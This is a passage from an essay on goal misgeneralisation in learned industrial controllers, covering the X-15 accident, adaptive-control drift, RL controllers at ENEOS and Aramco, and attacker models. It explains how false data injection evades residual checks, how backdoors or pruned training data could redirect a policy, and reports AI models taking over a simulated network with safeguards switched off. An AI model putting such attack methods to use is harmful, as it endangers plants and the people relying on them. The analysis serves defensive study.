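Engineers learned the value of a fallback partly from adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while running instead of taking them from a table. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes one that flew on the X-15, a rocket plane that reached 354,200 feet. At the top of a flight the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to have much effect, but their effect grew rapidly during re-entry. The adaptive controller needed neither air-data readings nor accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. It raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the resulting small oscillation passed a preset size. The designers hoped this would keep the gain near its critical value, the highest at which the loop remained stable.

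NASA used the system on 65 flights. Outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, it was better than the fixed-gain systems of the other two X-15s. Pilots rated them about equally in most other phases. But the gain was not near its critical value most of the time. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements drove it too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage let it climb too high, because the slack absorbed small movements and left no oscillation to detect.

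The danger was a gain that was too high. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one, a modest pitch command arrived while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. On both, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the fast oscillation that should have brought the gain down, so the gain rose further and the loop became unstable. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control used up the movement needed for roll control.

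The problem returned on November 15, 1967, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The aircraft entered a spin and came out after three turns, diving upside down. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the case in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), it was still the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive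 flight controller.

Adams had a fallback. Procedure required him to disengage the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations would probably not have occurred if he had done so. The evidence suggests that he forgot while under an extremely high workload. A plant engineer might reasonably conclude that the switch to a fallback should be automatic.

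Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in simulation by assuming that the electrical disturbance reduced one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. When they replaced the old controller with a modern one, which adds an adaptive part to a gain schedule and allows for the limits of the actuators, the simulated aircraft recovered. Their conclusion that the modern design would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely is too strong, because the 80% loss is a guess and their model did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin, after which the real oscillations began. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller planned for its Space Launch System rocket still borrows concepts from the X-15's.

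The X-15 accident resembles goal misgeneralisation in one respect, which is that the gain changer relied on a proxy that failed. It treated the absence of a small oscillation as a sign that the gain was not too high, and this sign became unreliable once the electronics saturated. However, the outcome was a capability failure, and NASA's engineers could trace the fault through diagrams and flight records because the designers had chosen the proxy themselves.

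### A controller that looks settled

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure, but unmodelled fast behaviour makes those facts impossible to know exactly. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) worked out what happens when the assumption is false in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

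In the simplest of these algorithms, each gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of two signals. One is the signal $w$ that the gain multiplies, such as the plant's measured output, and the other is the error $e$ between that output and the desired one. Suppose that a small sinusoidal disturbance affects the measurement. It enters both signals at once, so that $w = b + c\sin\omega t$ and $e = a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$. The accumulated change in the gain is then proportional to

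$$\int_0^t w\,e\,d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos\varphi\; t \;+\; \text{bounded terms}$$

The first term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts, so the gain drifts without limit. No real loop is stable at every gain.

The plant in their simulations shows how much margin this can consume. The designer's model is $2/(s+1)$, a simple lag, but the true plant also contains two fast, well-damped modes:

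$$P(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

With a fixed feedback gain $k$, the loop's behaviour depends on the polynomial $s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458k$. The standard stability test requires $31\times 259 > 229+458k$, or $k$ below about 17. The simulations started at 0.65, so a fixed controller would have had a very large gain margin of about 26. With a constant target and a modest sinusoidal disturbance, the adaptive controller's output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while its feedback gain drifted through this entire margin and the loop went unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. Weaker disturbances only delayed it. The delay varies with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes the controller last four times as long.

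An operator watching only the output would have seen a controller working normally. The cooling policy would also appear to work normally before the server load shifts, although its hidden fault does not lead to a breakdown.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier report of the same title, had concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The milder 1985 version limits this verdict to the algorithms as published and allows that sufficiently varied input signals might help, in what it calls "a delicate engineering tradeoff". Until someone solved the problem, it recommended adaptive control only where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, possibly by switching to "known stable backup controllers" or adding other "safety nets". The control theorist Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper,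 suggested monitoring whether the signals carry enough information and, if they don't, adding test signals or switching off the adaptation. His rule of thumb was "don't fit a model to bad data". A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, offers proper stability margins for linear plants whose full state engineers can measure.

The drift that Rohrs and colleagues found is a risk for controllers that keep learning while they run. Freezing a policy's weights prevents this drift, which is a good reason to do it. But Åström's rule also applies to the policy's training, and by that rule the server hall's simulated weeks were bad data for telling the racks from the return air.

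### A guarantee and its conditions

Control theorists have also proved guarantees for adapting controllers when an adversary chooses the disturbances. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, consider a linear plant:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t, \qquad z_t = C_t x_t + E_t u_t$$

The adversary picks the disturbance $w_t$, the controller responds to the state with $u_t = -K_t x_t$, and $z_t$ collects the quantities that the designers want to keep small. The safety constraint limits how far the plant may amplify a disturbance:

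$$\sup_{w\neq 0}\; \frac{\lVert z\rVert_2}{\lVert w\rVert_2} < \gamma$$

At each step, the controller learns the cost matrices $C_t$ and $E_t$ only after acting, then recomputes the gain matrix $K_t$ from all the costs so far. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the first gain matrix stabilises the plant and satisfies the constraint, every later one does too. They also bound the regret, measured against the best fixed gain matrix in hindsight. The bound grows logarithmically with running time, so each doubling of the running time adds the same amount.

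The method was tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant that makes two products from four reactants and is unstable without feedback. One attack injected arbitrary bounded disturbances, and another temporarily cancelled the controller's commands. Regret stayed within its bound in both cases.

The theorem requires that the plant be linear, that the designers know $A$ and $B$, and that the controller read the entire state correctly, so it does not cover an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. The proof also assumes that the constants make one awkward term harmless, which the paper leaves for future work. The constraint does not set a fixed limit on temperature or pressure, because it allows the deviation to double when the disturbance doubles. When the second attack cancels the commands, an unstable plant runs without feedback, however good $K_t$ is.

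Even so, the method has the advantage of calculating its gains directly from the designers' cost matrices, so there is no stage at which a proxy could replace the intended goal. A policy network loses that advantage, and a stability proof would not restore it.

### Learned controllers in working plants

Companies have put learned controllers into real plants with many of these remedies in place. One has run for more than four years at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had failed to manage two valves that affect the liquid level in a distillation column and its use of waste heat, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the reinforcement-learning controller, developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It sets the valves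 directly, unlike the policy in the server hall.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022, resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and was formally adopted in March 2023. The company says the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. That baseline is fair for this column, but it compares the controller with people turning two valves, not with another automatic method. In 2026 an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, said the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. In its first year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock.

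The safeguards on ENEOS and Yokogawa's controller are thorough. The companies trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and returned it to training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in those they accepted. It began controlling the valves itself only after that, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. Operators can stop it at any time and go back to conventional control.

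In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that nervous operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Such movements could reflect skill or a wrong goal. Here the operators could judge by results, since the plant measures the column level, which the controller aims to keep within 5% of its target.

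The evidence on robustness is less clear than the summary suggests. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The customer story, however, describes a new, more stable version that began operation in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, they conflict on whether a trained policy kept working after the plant's dynamics changed.

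A second, newer and larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several of Yokogawa's learned controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical used in the unit, and about 5% in electricity. It states no baseline, and the detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa trained these controllers in a simulator too, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions.

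A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) said a typical project takes one to two years, and expected people to remain involved. He described the controller's boundaries as part of its training, which penalises it for moving away from the desired outcome. Such a penalty, like the one for hot racks in the server hall, is weaker than a limit outside the policy, such as the rule-based limits at ENEOS, which do not depend on what the policy learned.

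Luo and colleagues describe two safeguards on the cooling controller that Google and DeepMind built with Trane. The controller discarded any action that it predicted would break a constraint, and the building's management system could alter any action the controller chose. Only the first safeguard relies on learned predictions, which may fail after a shift.

None of these accounts describes a plant incident in which a learned controller competently pursued the wrong goal. This is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because the companies involved supplied most of the information and the accounts cover few plants. An incident might also go unrecognised, because maintenance staff would probably attribute a hot rack to poor airflow. Even a four-year record without failures is limited evidence, since a controller that went wrong at random once every ten years on average would have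 about a two-in-three chance of achieving it.

A good operating record also can't rule out that a controller is pursuing a proxy that has yet to diverge from the intended goal. The ENEOS results are good evidence that a learned controller can keep its skills through hot summers and changing feedstock, but they can't show which sensors it relies on or what it would do if those sensors stopped agreeing with the rest.

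### A fault inside the envelope

The engineering view is most open to criticism for its reliance on operating envelopes. Engineers define an envelope using the variables they know to be important, but a policy may depend on a relationship between variables that nobody thought to include.

Suppose the server hall's engineers validate the policy over ranges of outdoor temperature, total server load and chilled-water temperature. The operators then concentrate the computing work on a few racks. Total load stays the same, so all three variables remain within their ranges, and the supply air stays within its bound. If the policy requests air at 25°C, the warmest it may request, and 40% of the air entering the hottest rack is 45°C exhaust leaking round from the back, the rack takes in air at $0.6\times25 + 0.4\times45 = 33$°C. That is six degrees above its limit, yet the return air reads a satisfactory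 37°C. These numbers are invented, but ordinary conditions could produce them. The X-15's gain changer had a similar weakness, since its troubles came from slack, saturation and electrical noise, none of which appears on a chart of altitude against speed.

More testing helps only if it varies the relevant conditions. Ten variables at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, which a fast simulator could run. But if every simulated rack carries the same load, none of those combinations will make rack temperatures diverge from the return-air temperature.

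A good reply from control engineering is to set a limit on the quantity that matters. If any rack sensor reads above 29°C, the plant can switch to a fallback controller that cools according to the rack readings. This works even if nobody has discovered the proxy, and it would have caught the fault in the example. It requires a trustworthy measurement of what the designers care about and a fallback that can act in time. Rack temperature meets both requirements, but compressor wear that becomes visible only after months does not, nor does a product defect that only a laboratory test can find.

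## The view that an attacker, not chance, sets the conditions

Switching to a fallback controller when a rack passes 29°C works only if the rack readings are accurate. A sensor that fails by chance is unlikely to fail at the worst moment and also push the plant in the most harmful direction, but an attacker can arrange both. Controllers are usually tested by running them through typical conditions and estimating from the results how often they will fail in use. Security researchers see a gap in this method because the estimate holds only if nobody selects the conditions the controller meets in use.

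Let $\theta$ again be a full set of plant conditions, and let $L(\theta)$ be the return a policy loses under them. Testing estimates the average loss, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]$, over the conditions that normally occur. An attacker who can bring about any $\theta$ in a set $A$ can impose the largest loss in that set, $\max_{\theta \in A} L(\theta)$, however rarely those conditions normally occur. Suppose one week in a million is harmful. A test of 10,000 simulated weeks has about a 1% chance of including such a week, but an attacker who knows which conditions make it harmful may be able to cause them every week. In the invented figures for the server hall, an attacker who could produce the exposing weeks at will would raise the average loss of the policy that tracks return air from 0.004 to at least 0.8.

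The same objection applies to spare sensors. If two sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But an attacker inside the network that carries both readings can falsify them together. A long record of safe operation, such as the four years at ENEOS's plant, is evidence about attacks only if somebody tried one.

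None of this establishes that an attacker can do serious harm. If $A$ contains only conditions that the policy handles well, the worst of them is harmless. The size of the threat depends on what attackers can reach, what they know and what they want.

### Stopping a plant and steering it

An attacker who erases the cooling controller's software merely disrupts the plant. Inducing misalignment would mean getting the controller to hold the racks at 33°C, so that it corrects for disturbances to maintain the temperature the attacker chose.

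The phrase "adversarially induced misalignment" has no settled definition. Schott and colleagues use "adversarial attacks" to mean perturbations that somebody designs to mislead a neural network, and distinguish them from the uncertainty in any real environment. One standard aim of such attacks is to find the smallest input change that alters the network's output at all. By that measure, an attack on the cooling policy would succeed if it altered the fan speed for a single step. Even a large drop in return may only mean the attacker has confused the controller. To demonstrate induced misalignment, experimenters would have to name the attacker's goal in advance and show that the controller achieves it reliably, preferably while something else disturbs the plant.

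False sensor readings are a borderline case. If every rack sensor reads six degrees low, a policy that tries to keep the racks at 27°C will keep them at 33°C. Its network hasn't changed, so someone who locates goals inside the network would say that the policy has the same goal as before but is receiving inaccurate temperature readings. Someone who judges goals by behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do, could equally describe it as competently pursuing 33°C. Under either description, the servers overheat, and it is the sensors that need repair, not the policy.

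### What an attacker might reach

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system beforehand, which data they can read and which signals they can alter. An attacker may have only some of these abilities. For example, someone who can change a temperature reading but knows nothing about the plant can disrupt it but can't predict how. Researchers often assume an attacker who knows everything about the plant, the controller and the detector. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, defends this assumption as a worst-case benchmark but acknowledges that real attackers may have partial knowledge or none. The assumption makes for a demanding test of a defence, but a paper whose attack depends on full knowledge has not shown that the attack is practical.

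Conventional control systems give an attacker signals and surroundings to tamper with. A learned controller adds its training.

| What the attacker alters | What this could allow in principle | Example in the server hall |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The controller acts skilfully on a false picture of the plant | Racks appear cooler than they are, and the policy cuts the cooling |
| Actuator commands | The plant does something the controller did not choose | Fans run slower than the policy asked |
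| Surroundings | Genuine but unusual conditions expose a fault the policy already has | Heavy computing jobs all land on a few racks |
| Training data | The policy learns a false relationship, or a hidden response to some trigger | Old records show hot racks as cool |
| Simulator | The policy becomes skilful at running a plant that does not exist | Simulated racks warm up too slowly |
| Reward signal | Training itself favours the attacker's goal | Overheating carries no penalty on certain days |

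Tampering with the readings a finished controller receives or the commands it sends is a run-time attack. An attacker who can do both can also carry out what *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* calls a covert attack, changing what the plant does and then altering the readings to hide the change.

An attacker who changes a controller's surroundings may not need access to the control network. The policy that tracks return air already contains its fault, and anyone able to concentrate the computing work could trigger it. Every reading would be genuine, so a search for false data would find nothing. The attack would be difficult, because customers of a data centre seldom choose which racks run their jobs, and they would first have to know about the policy's weakness.

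Interference with training can take effect long after the attacker has gone. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour planted in training and set off by a trigger. An attacker may also have subtler options, such as deleting the few simulated weeks with uneven server load. The remaining data would all be correct, but nothing in training would distinguish the racks from the return air. The result would be deliberately caused goal misgeneralisation, a term that does not cover tampering with the reward.

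Attacks on simulators have a partial precedent. Researchers at SentinelLabs analysed fast16, malware from 2005, and concluded from how it altered other programs that its makers were targeting precise calculation software for engineering and physical simulation. According to SecurityWeek, they think it could have introduced small, systematic errors that degraded engineered systems over time. Their judgement about the code's purpose doesn't show that any machine failed because of it, and the software it targeted wasn't used to train controllers.

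### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an industrial process, also involved no learned controller. The malware targeted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that it contained two different attacks, which popular accounts tend to treat as one.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. While it ran, the control-room screens and any alarm software received a 21-second recording of normal readings, played in a loop. The plant's control program kept running on these false values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It used no recording, despite what many accounts say. Any display of rotor speed would have kept its last normal value, because the attack suspended the code that updated the display.

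The attackers' code took over from the controller instead of redirecting it, so for the most part this was not induced misalignment. The plant's small, separate controllers for releasing excess pressure come closer to it. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that they kept their valves shut because they misread the rising pressure as normal. If so, they were working as their designers intended, but from a false measurement.

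The attackers also held back. Their pressure attack monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently so it could stop short of a disaster, and Langner infers that they wanted the rotors to wear out early. Centrifuges at the plant broke frequently, so a few more breakages would look like bad luck. An engineer watching for sudden failures could miss this kind of damage for months.

Stuxnet is weaker evidence about how easily others could do the same. The pressure attack required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and a modest change in layout, of the kind Iran later made, would have made it useless. Nobody outside knows how many controllers the malware reached, and Langner accepts that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. He nonetheless expected others to copy its tactics, and argued that they would not need a state's resources. The attack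 also worked through the plant's own protection system. Attackers targeted this kind of system again in 2017, when the TRITON malware reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant.

### False readings that agree with one another

Replaying old readings is a crude deception, since they will soon stop matching those from any sensor the attacker has missed. Power grids have long had a way to detect such mismatches. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from the combined readings of many meters, then calculates what each meter should show. The difference between a meter's actual reading and the calculated value is called a residual, and a large residual suggests bad data.

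Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way past this check. Write $z$ for the list of meter readings, $\hat x$ for the estimated state, and $H$ for the matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residuals are $z - H\hat x$. Now suppose the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate moves by exactly $c$, and

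$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x$$

The residuals are the same as before, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is. The check relies on the assumption that bad readings disagree with good ones, which is reasonable for meters that fail by accident.

The simplest version of the attack in the server hall would lower every air-temperature reading by six degrees. The differences between sensors stay the same, so a check that compares them finds nothing wrong. The hottest rack again reaches 33°C, but the screen shows 27°C, so the switch to the fallback controller never happens. Energy use falls, which the operators may see as an improvement. A technician with a hand-held thermometer would discover the fault at once. The temperature sensors inside the servers might also reveal it, unless the attacker had compromised those too.

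Liu and colleagues distinguish random attacks, which put any error into the estimate, from targeted attacks, which put a chosen error into a chosen quantity. This is close to the difference between disrupting a controller and redirecting it. They found random attacks easier, but in a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to falsify one quantity by a specific amount still had to compromise only 10 meters in most cases.

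Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are strict. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in protected places. The mathematics uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. A chiller plant isn't linear either, so exact concealment would be harder there than the equation suggests. The equation also suggests that adding more sensors to the same network helps defenders less than having a few that an attacker can't alter.

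### Attacks on industry in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program. CERT Polska adds that the attackers' access to the farms created a risk of interrupted generation, though losing the output of all of them would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

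A second, smaller heat and power plant did suffer physical effects, which became public only in August. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depended on the plant kept their heating.

All of this was disruption. At the larger plant, the attackers spent a long time inside the network and stole sensitive operational information, the sort of preparation a subtler attack would also need. They then used their access to try to destroy data.

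AI may reduce the work an attack requires. In 2026 researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on another. PLCs are the small computers that run industrial equipment directly. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work cost $535.74 and took about eight and a half hours. The researchers were able to run their own code on the device, but they had to steer the model past dead ends, and TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that a further attempt left the controller permanently unusable. An attacker who can run code on a controller also needs much more knowledge to decide what to do with the process it controls.

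In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and its partners warned that unnamed groups were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in American industry. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

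In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy without human help. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

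The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Zero Energy imitates a company's offices and research department, so the result is more about how an attacker could reach a plant than about the plant itself. This is relevant because the attackers at the larger Polish plant also moved through its ordinary computer systems. An earlier AISI test simulated a seven-step attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

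### Why an attacker might not bother

Breaking in has become easier, but it was seldom the hardest part of an attack on a physical process. Vinayak Godse, who heads the Data Security Council of India, argues in an opinion piece that attackers were short of process engineers who understood what would happen afterwards. He thinks AI is easing this shortage because one model can read engineering diagrams, manuals and control programs together. This is plausible, but he does not test it. Forescout's researchers concluded that the difficulty and cost of their own method would, for now, make it less attractive than easier alternatives.

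Those alternatives are a serious objection to applying the security view to learned controllers. Someone who wants a plant to stop can wipe its computers, as the attackers in Poland tried to do. Someone who wants the server hall hotter and can already write to its control system can raise the temperature setpoint. Neither attacker has any reason to study a neural network. Redirecting the policy makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the harm to continue unnoticed, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did, or who can reach the sensors or the training process but not the setpoints.

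An attacker might still need less knowledge of the physical process if the controller is learned. Stuxnet's makers had to work out how to strain a centrifuge without wrecking it. A trained policy can already steer its plant, so an attacker who could redirect that skill might have less to work out. They would need to understand the policy instead, and experiments on learned policies can test whether that understanding is enough to give it a new goal.

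## Whether a controller has a goal at all

An attacker can give a policy a new goal only if policies can have goals, and a control engineer might doubt that they can. The cooling policy is only a function from temperature readings to two targets. When the operators concentrate the computing work on a few racks, the readings no longer resemble those in training, and the function outputs poor targets. On this account, bad extrapolation fully explains the fault, and saying that the policy was trying to keep the return air cool adds nothing to the explanation.

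The usual reply goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. If an operator describes the controller as keeping the return air at 37°C as cheaply as it can, they can predict whether the racks will end up too hot or too cold and what will happen if someone wheels in a portable cooling unit, and they can check both predictions. They could predict neither from the description "it extrapolated badly".

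*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire would not explain the stone's curved path. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking ahead. Described as a rule, it is an enormous list of weights, whereas "it tries to win" is short and predicts a good deal. So a policy can be a plain mapping from inputs to outputs and still be easiest to predict by assuming it has a goal.

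### Goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues built into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let $h$ be a record of what a system did. Its probability under each kind of explanation is

$$p_{\text{goal}}(h)=\sum_{R} p(h\mid R)\,q(R), \qquad p_{\text{rule}}(h)=\sum_{d} p(h\mid d)\,q(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions and $d$ over possible input-output rules, and the weights $q$ express how plausible each was beforehand. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if, after a shift, it earns a low return and $p_{\text{goal}}(h) > p_{\text{rule}}(h)$ on average over its behaviour. The same calculation shows which reward function best explains the record.

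In the grid-world of Orseau and colleagues, an object could head for one of four balloons or follow one of more than $10^{14}$ fixed rules. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 100 million times more probable under the rules than under the goals. When it travelled to a balloon, its path was more probable under the goals, even when it took 66 steps instead of the 36 it needed. An object that turned at every wall was classed as a rule-follower, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls. The test could not have detected that goal because it was not one of the four considered.

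Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. For routes that ran efficiently to the goal's old position after it had moved, the probability of a goal was 0.9999. For routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path, it was about 0.07. The check is weaker than it looks because the researchers scripted the routes instead of recording trained agents, and because the rules they used as the alternative to a goal could take in only the type of square directly ahead, while their goal-seekers knew their own position. A rule that also used position could reproduce a route to a fixed corner exactly. However, it would need a separate entry for each square, and the entries for visited squares could not be used to predict moves from the others. Those moves can be predicted from a goal, which is the main reason to prefer it as an explanation.

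Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights over goals are hard to choose and that the sums soon become too large to compute. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid listing rules by scoring how much better a goal predicts actions than chance does. If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time when it has two options, the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

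A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In a grid-world test, the score for the true reward fell as the experimenters enlarged the target area, because more policies then did well by accident. Likewise, almost any setting keeps the racks cool in the server hall on a quiet night, so success then is little evidence of a goal.

The score also depends on which variables the experimenter measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, at one extreme, every deterministic policy is perfectly directed at producing its own actions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead offers a test of whether a system's dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs and acting optimally on them. Trained policies are seldom exactly optimal, so many would probably fail this test.

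In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. One of their objections is that behaviour may not reveal how specific a goal is. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time are different goals, and it is generally hard to tell from a player's behaviour which one they are pursuing. It is similarly hard to tell whether the cooling policy aims to keep the racks cool or only to keep the rack sensors reading low.

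Rajcic and Søgaard are right that whether a controller has a goal depends on the observer's choices, and Orseau and colleagues call their own probability subjective. But engineers only need to know whether two descriptions of a policy's goal predict different temperatures under some condition that could occur in the hall, not which description is true. If the predictions differ, engineers can create that condition in a simulator.

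### How low a return counts as failure

The definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low return, but Langosco and colleagues never define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out. The obvious reference points all have drawbacks. A policy can fall short of the best possible return and still improve on what the plant had before. The worst possible return is what a capable saboteur would achieve, so it is a poor yardstick for a controller that does harm as a by-product. The return from random actions is an inconsistent baseline because such actions change almost nothing in some environments and wreck others.

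Marklund and colleagues use two other values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is independent of the reward and comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

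$$V \;\le\; \eta\,V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary state of the world. In the 48-by-48 grid-world, people have already brought things close to a good square and keep improving them, so the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

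For the server hall, the natural baseline is the PID loops with fixed targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best return is 1 in every week, that the PID loops achieve 0.9 because they waste some energy, and that temperatures unrelated to the servers' needs would give 0.1. The policy that tracks return air lost 0.48 on average in the earlier calculation, so it achieves 0.52, and

$$\eta = \frac{0.9-0.52}{0.9-0.1} = 0.475$$

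The policy loses nearly half of what ordinary control provides. A policy that achieved 0.93 would also have some regret, but the operators would be right to keep it.

Marklund and colleagues had superintelligent AI in mind, and engineers would have to estimate the orthogonal value of a real plant by judgement. The definition also uses expected return, so a good average can hide a rare disaster. A controller that has broken down can be as catastrophic as one with a wrong goal, so engineers have to consider the return alongside the comparison of goals and rules.

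### What maze agents prefer

The scripted routes of Langosco and colleagues don't show whether trained agents behave regularly enough after a shift for goals to predict their behaviour. Brown and Young tested this on a much larger scale. Their mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent receives an image of the maze, earns 1 point for reaching the target, loses 0.1 for any other move, and has 200 steps. Twelve agents each learned one target, such as a red cross, over 3 million steps. Brown and Young then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second targets, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

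For the tests they used 24 objects, including one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a target. These make 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first. The score $s$ that they gave each object for each agent works much like a chess rating:

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Training did not rule out such cycles, because it rewarded agents for reaching a single target in each maze, not for how they chose between unfamiliar pairs of objects. Yet scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure covers 297 of 298 agents, most of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, and excludes near-ties.

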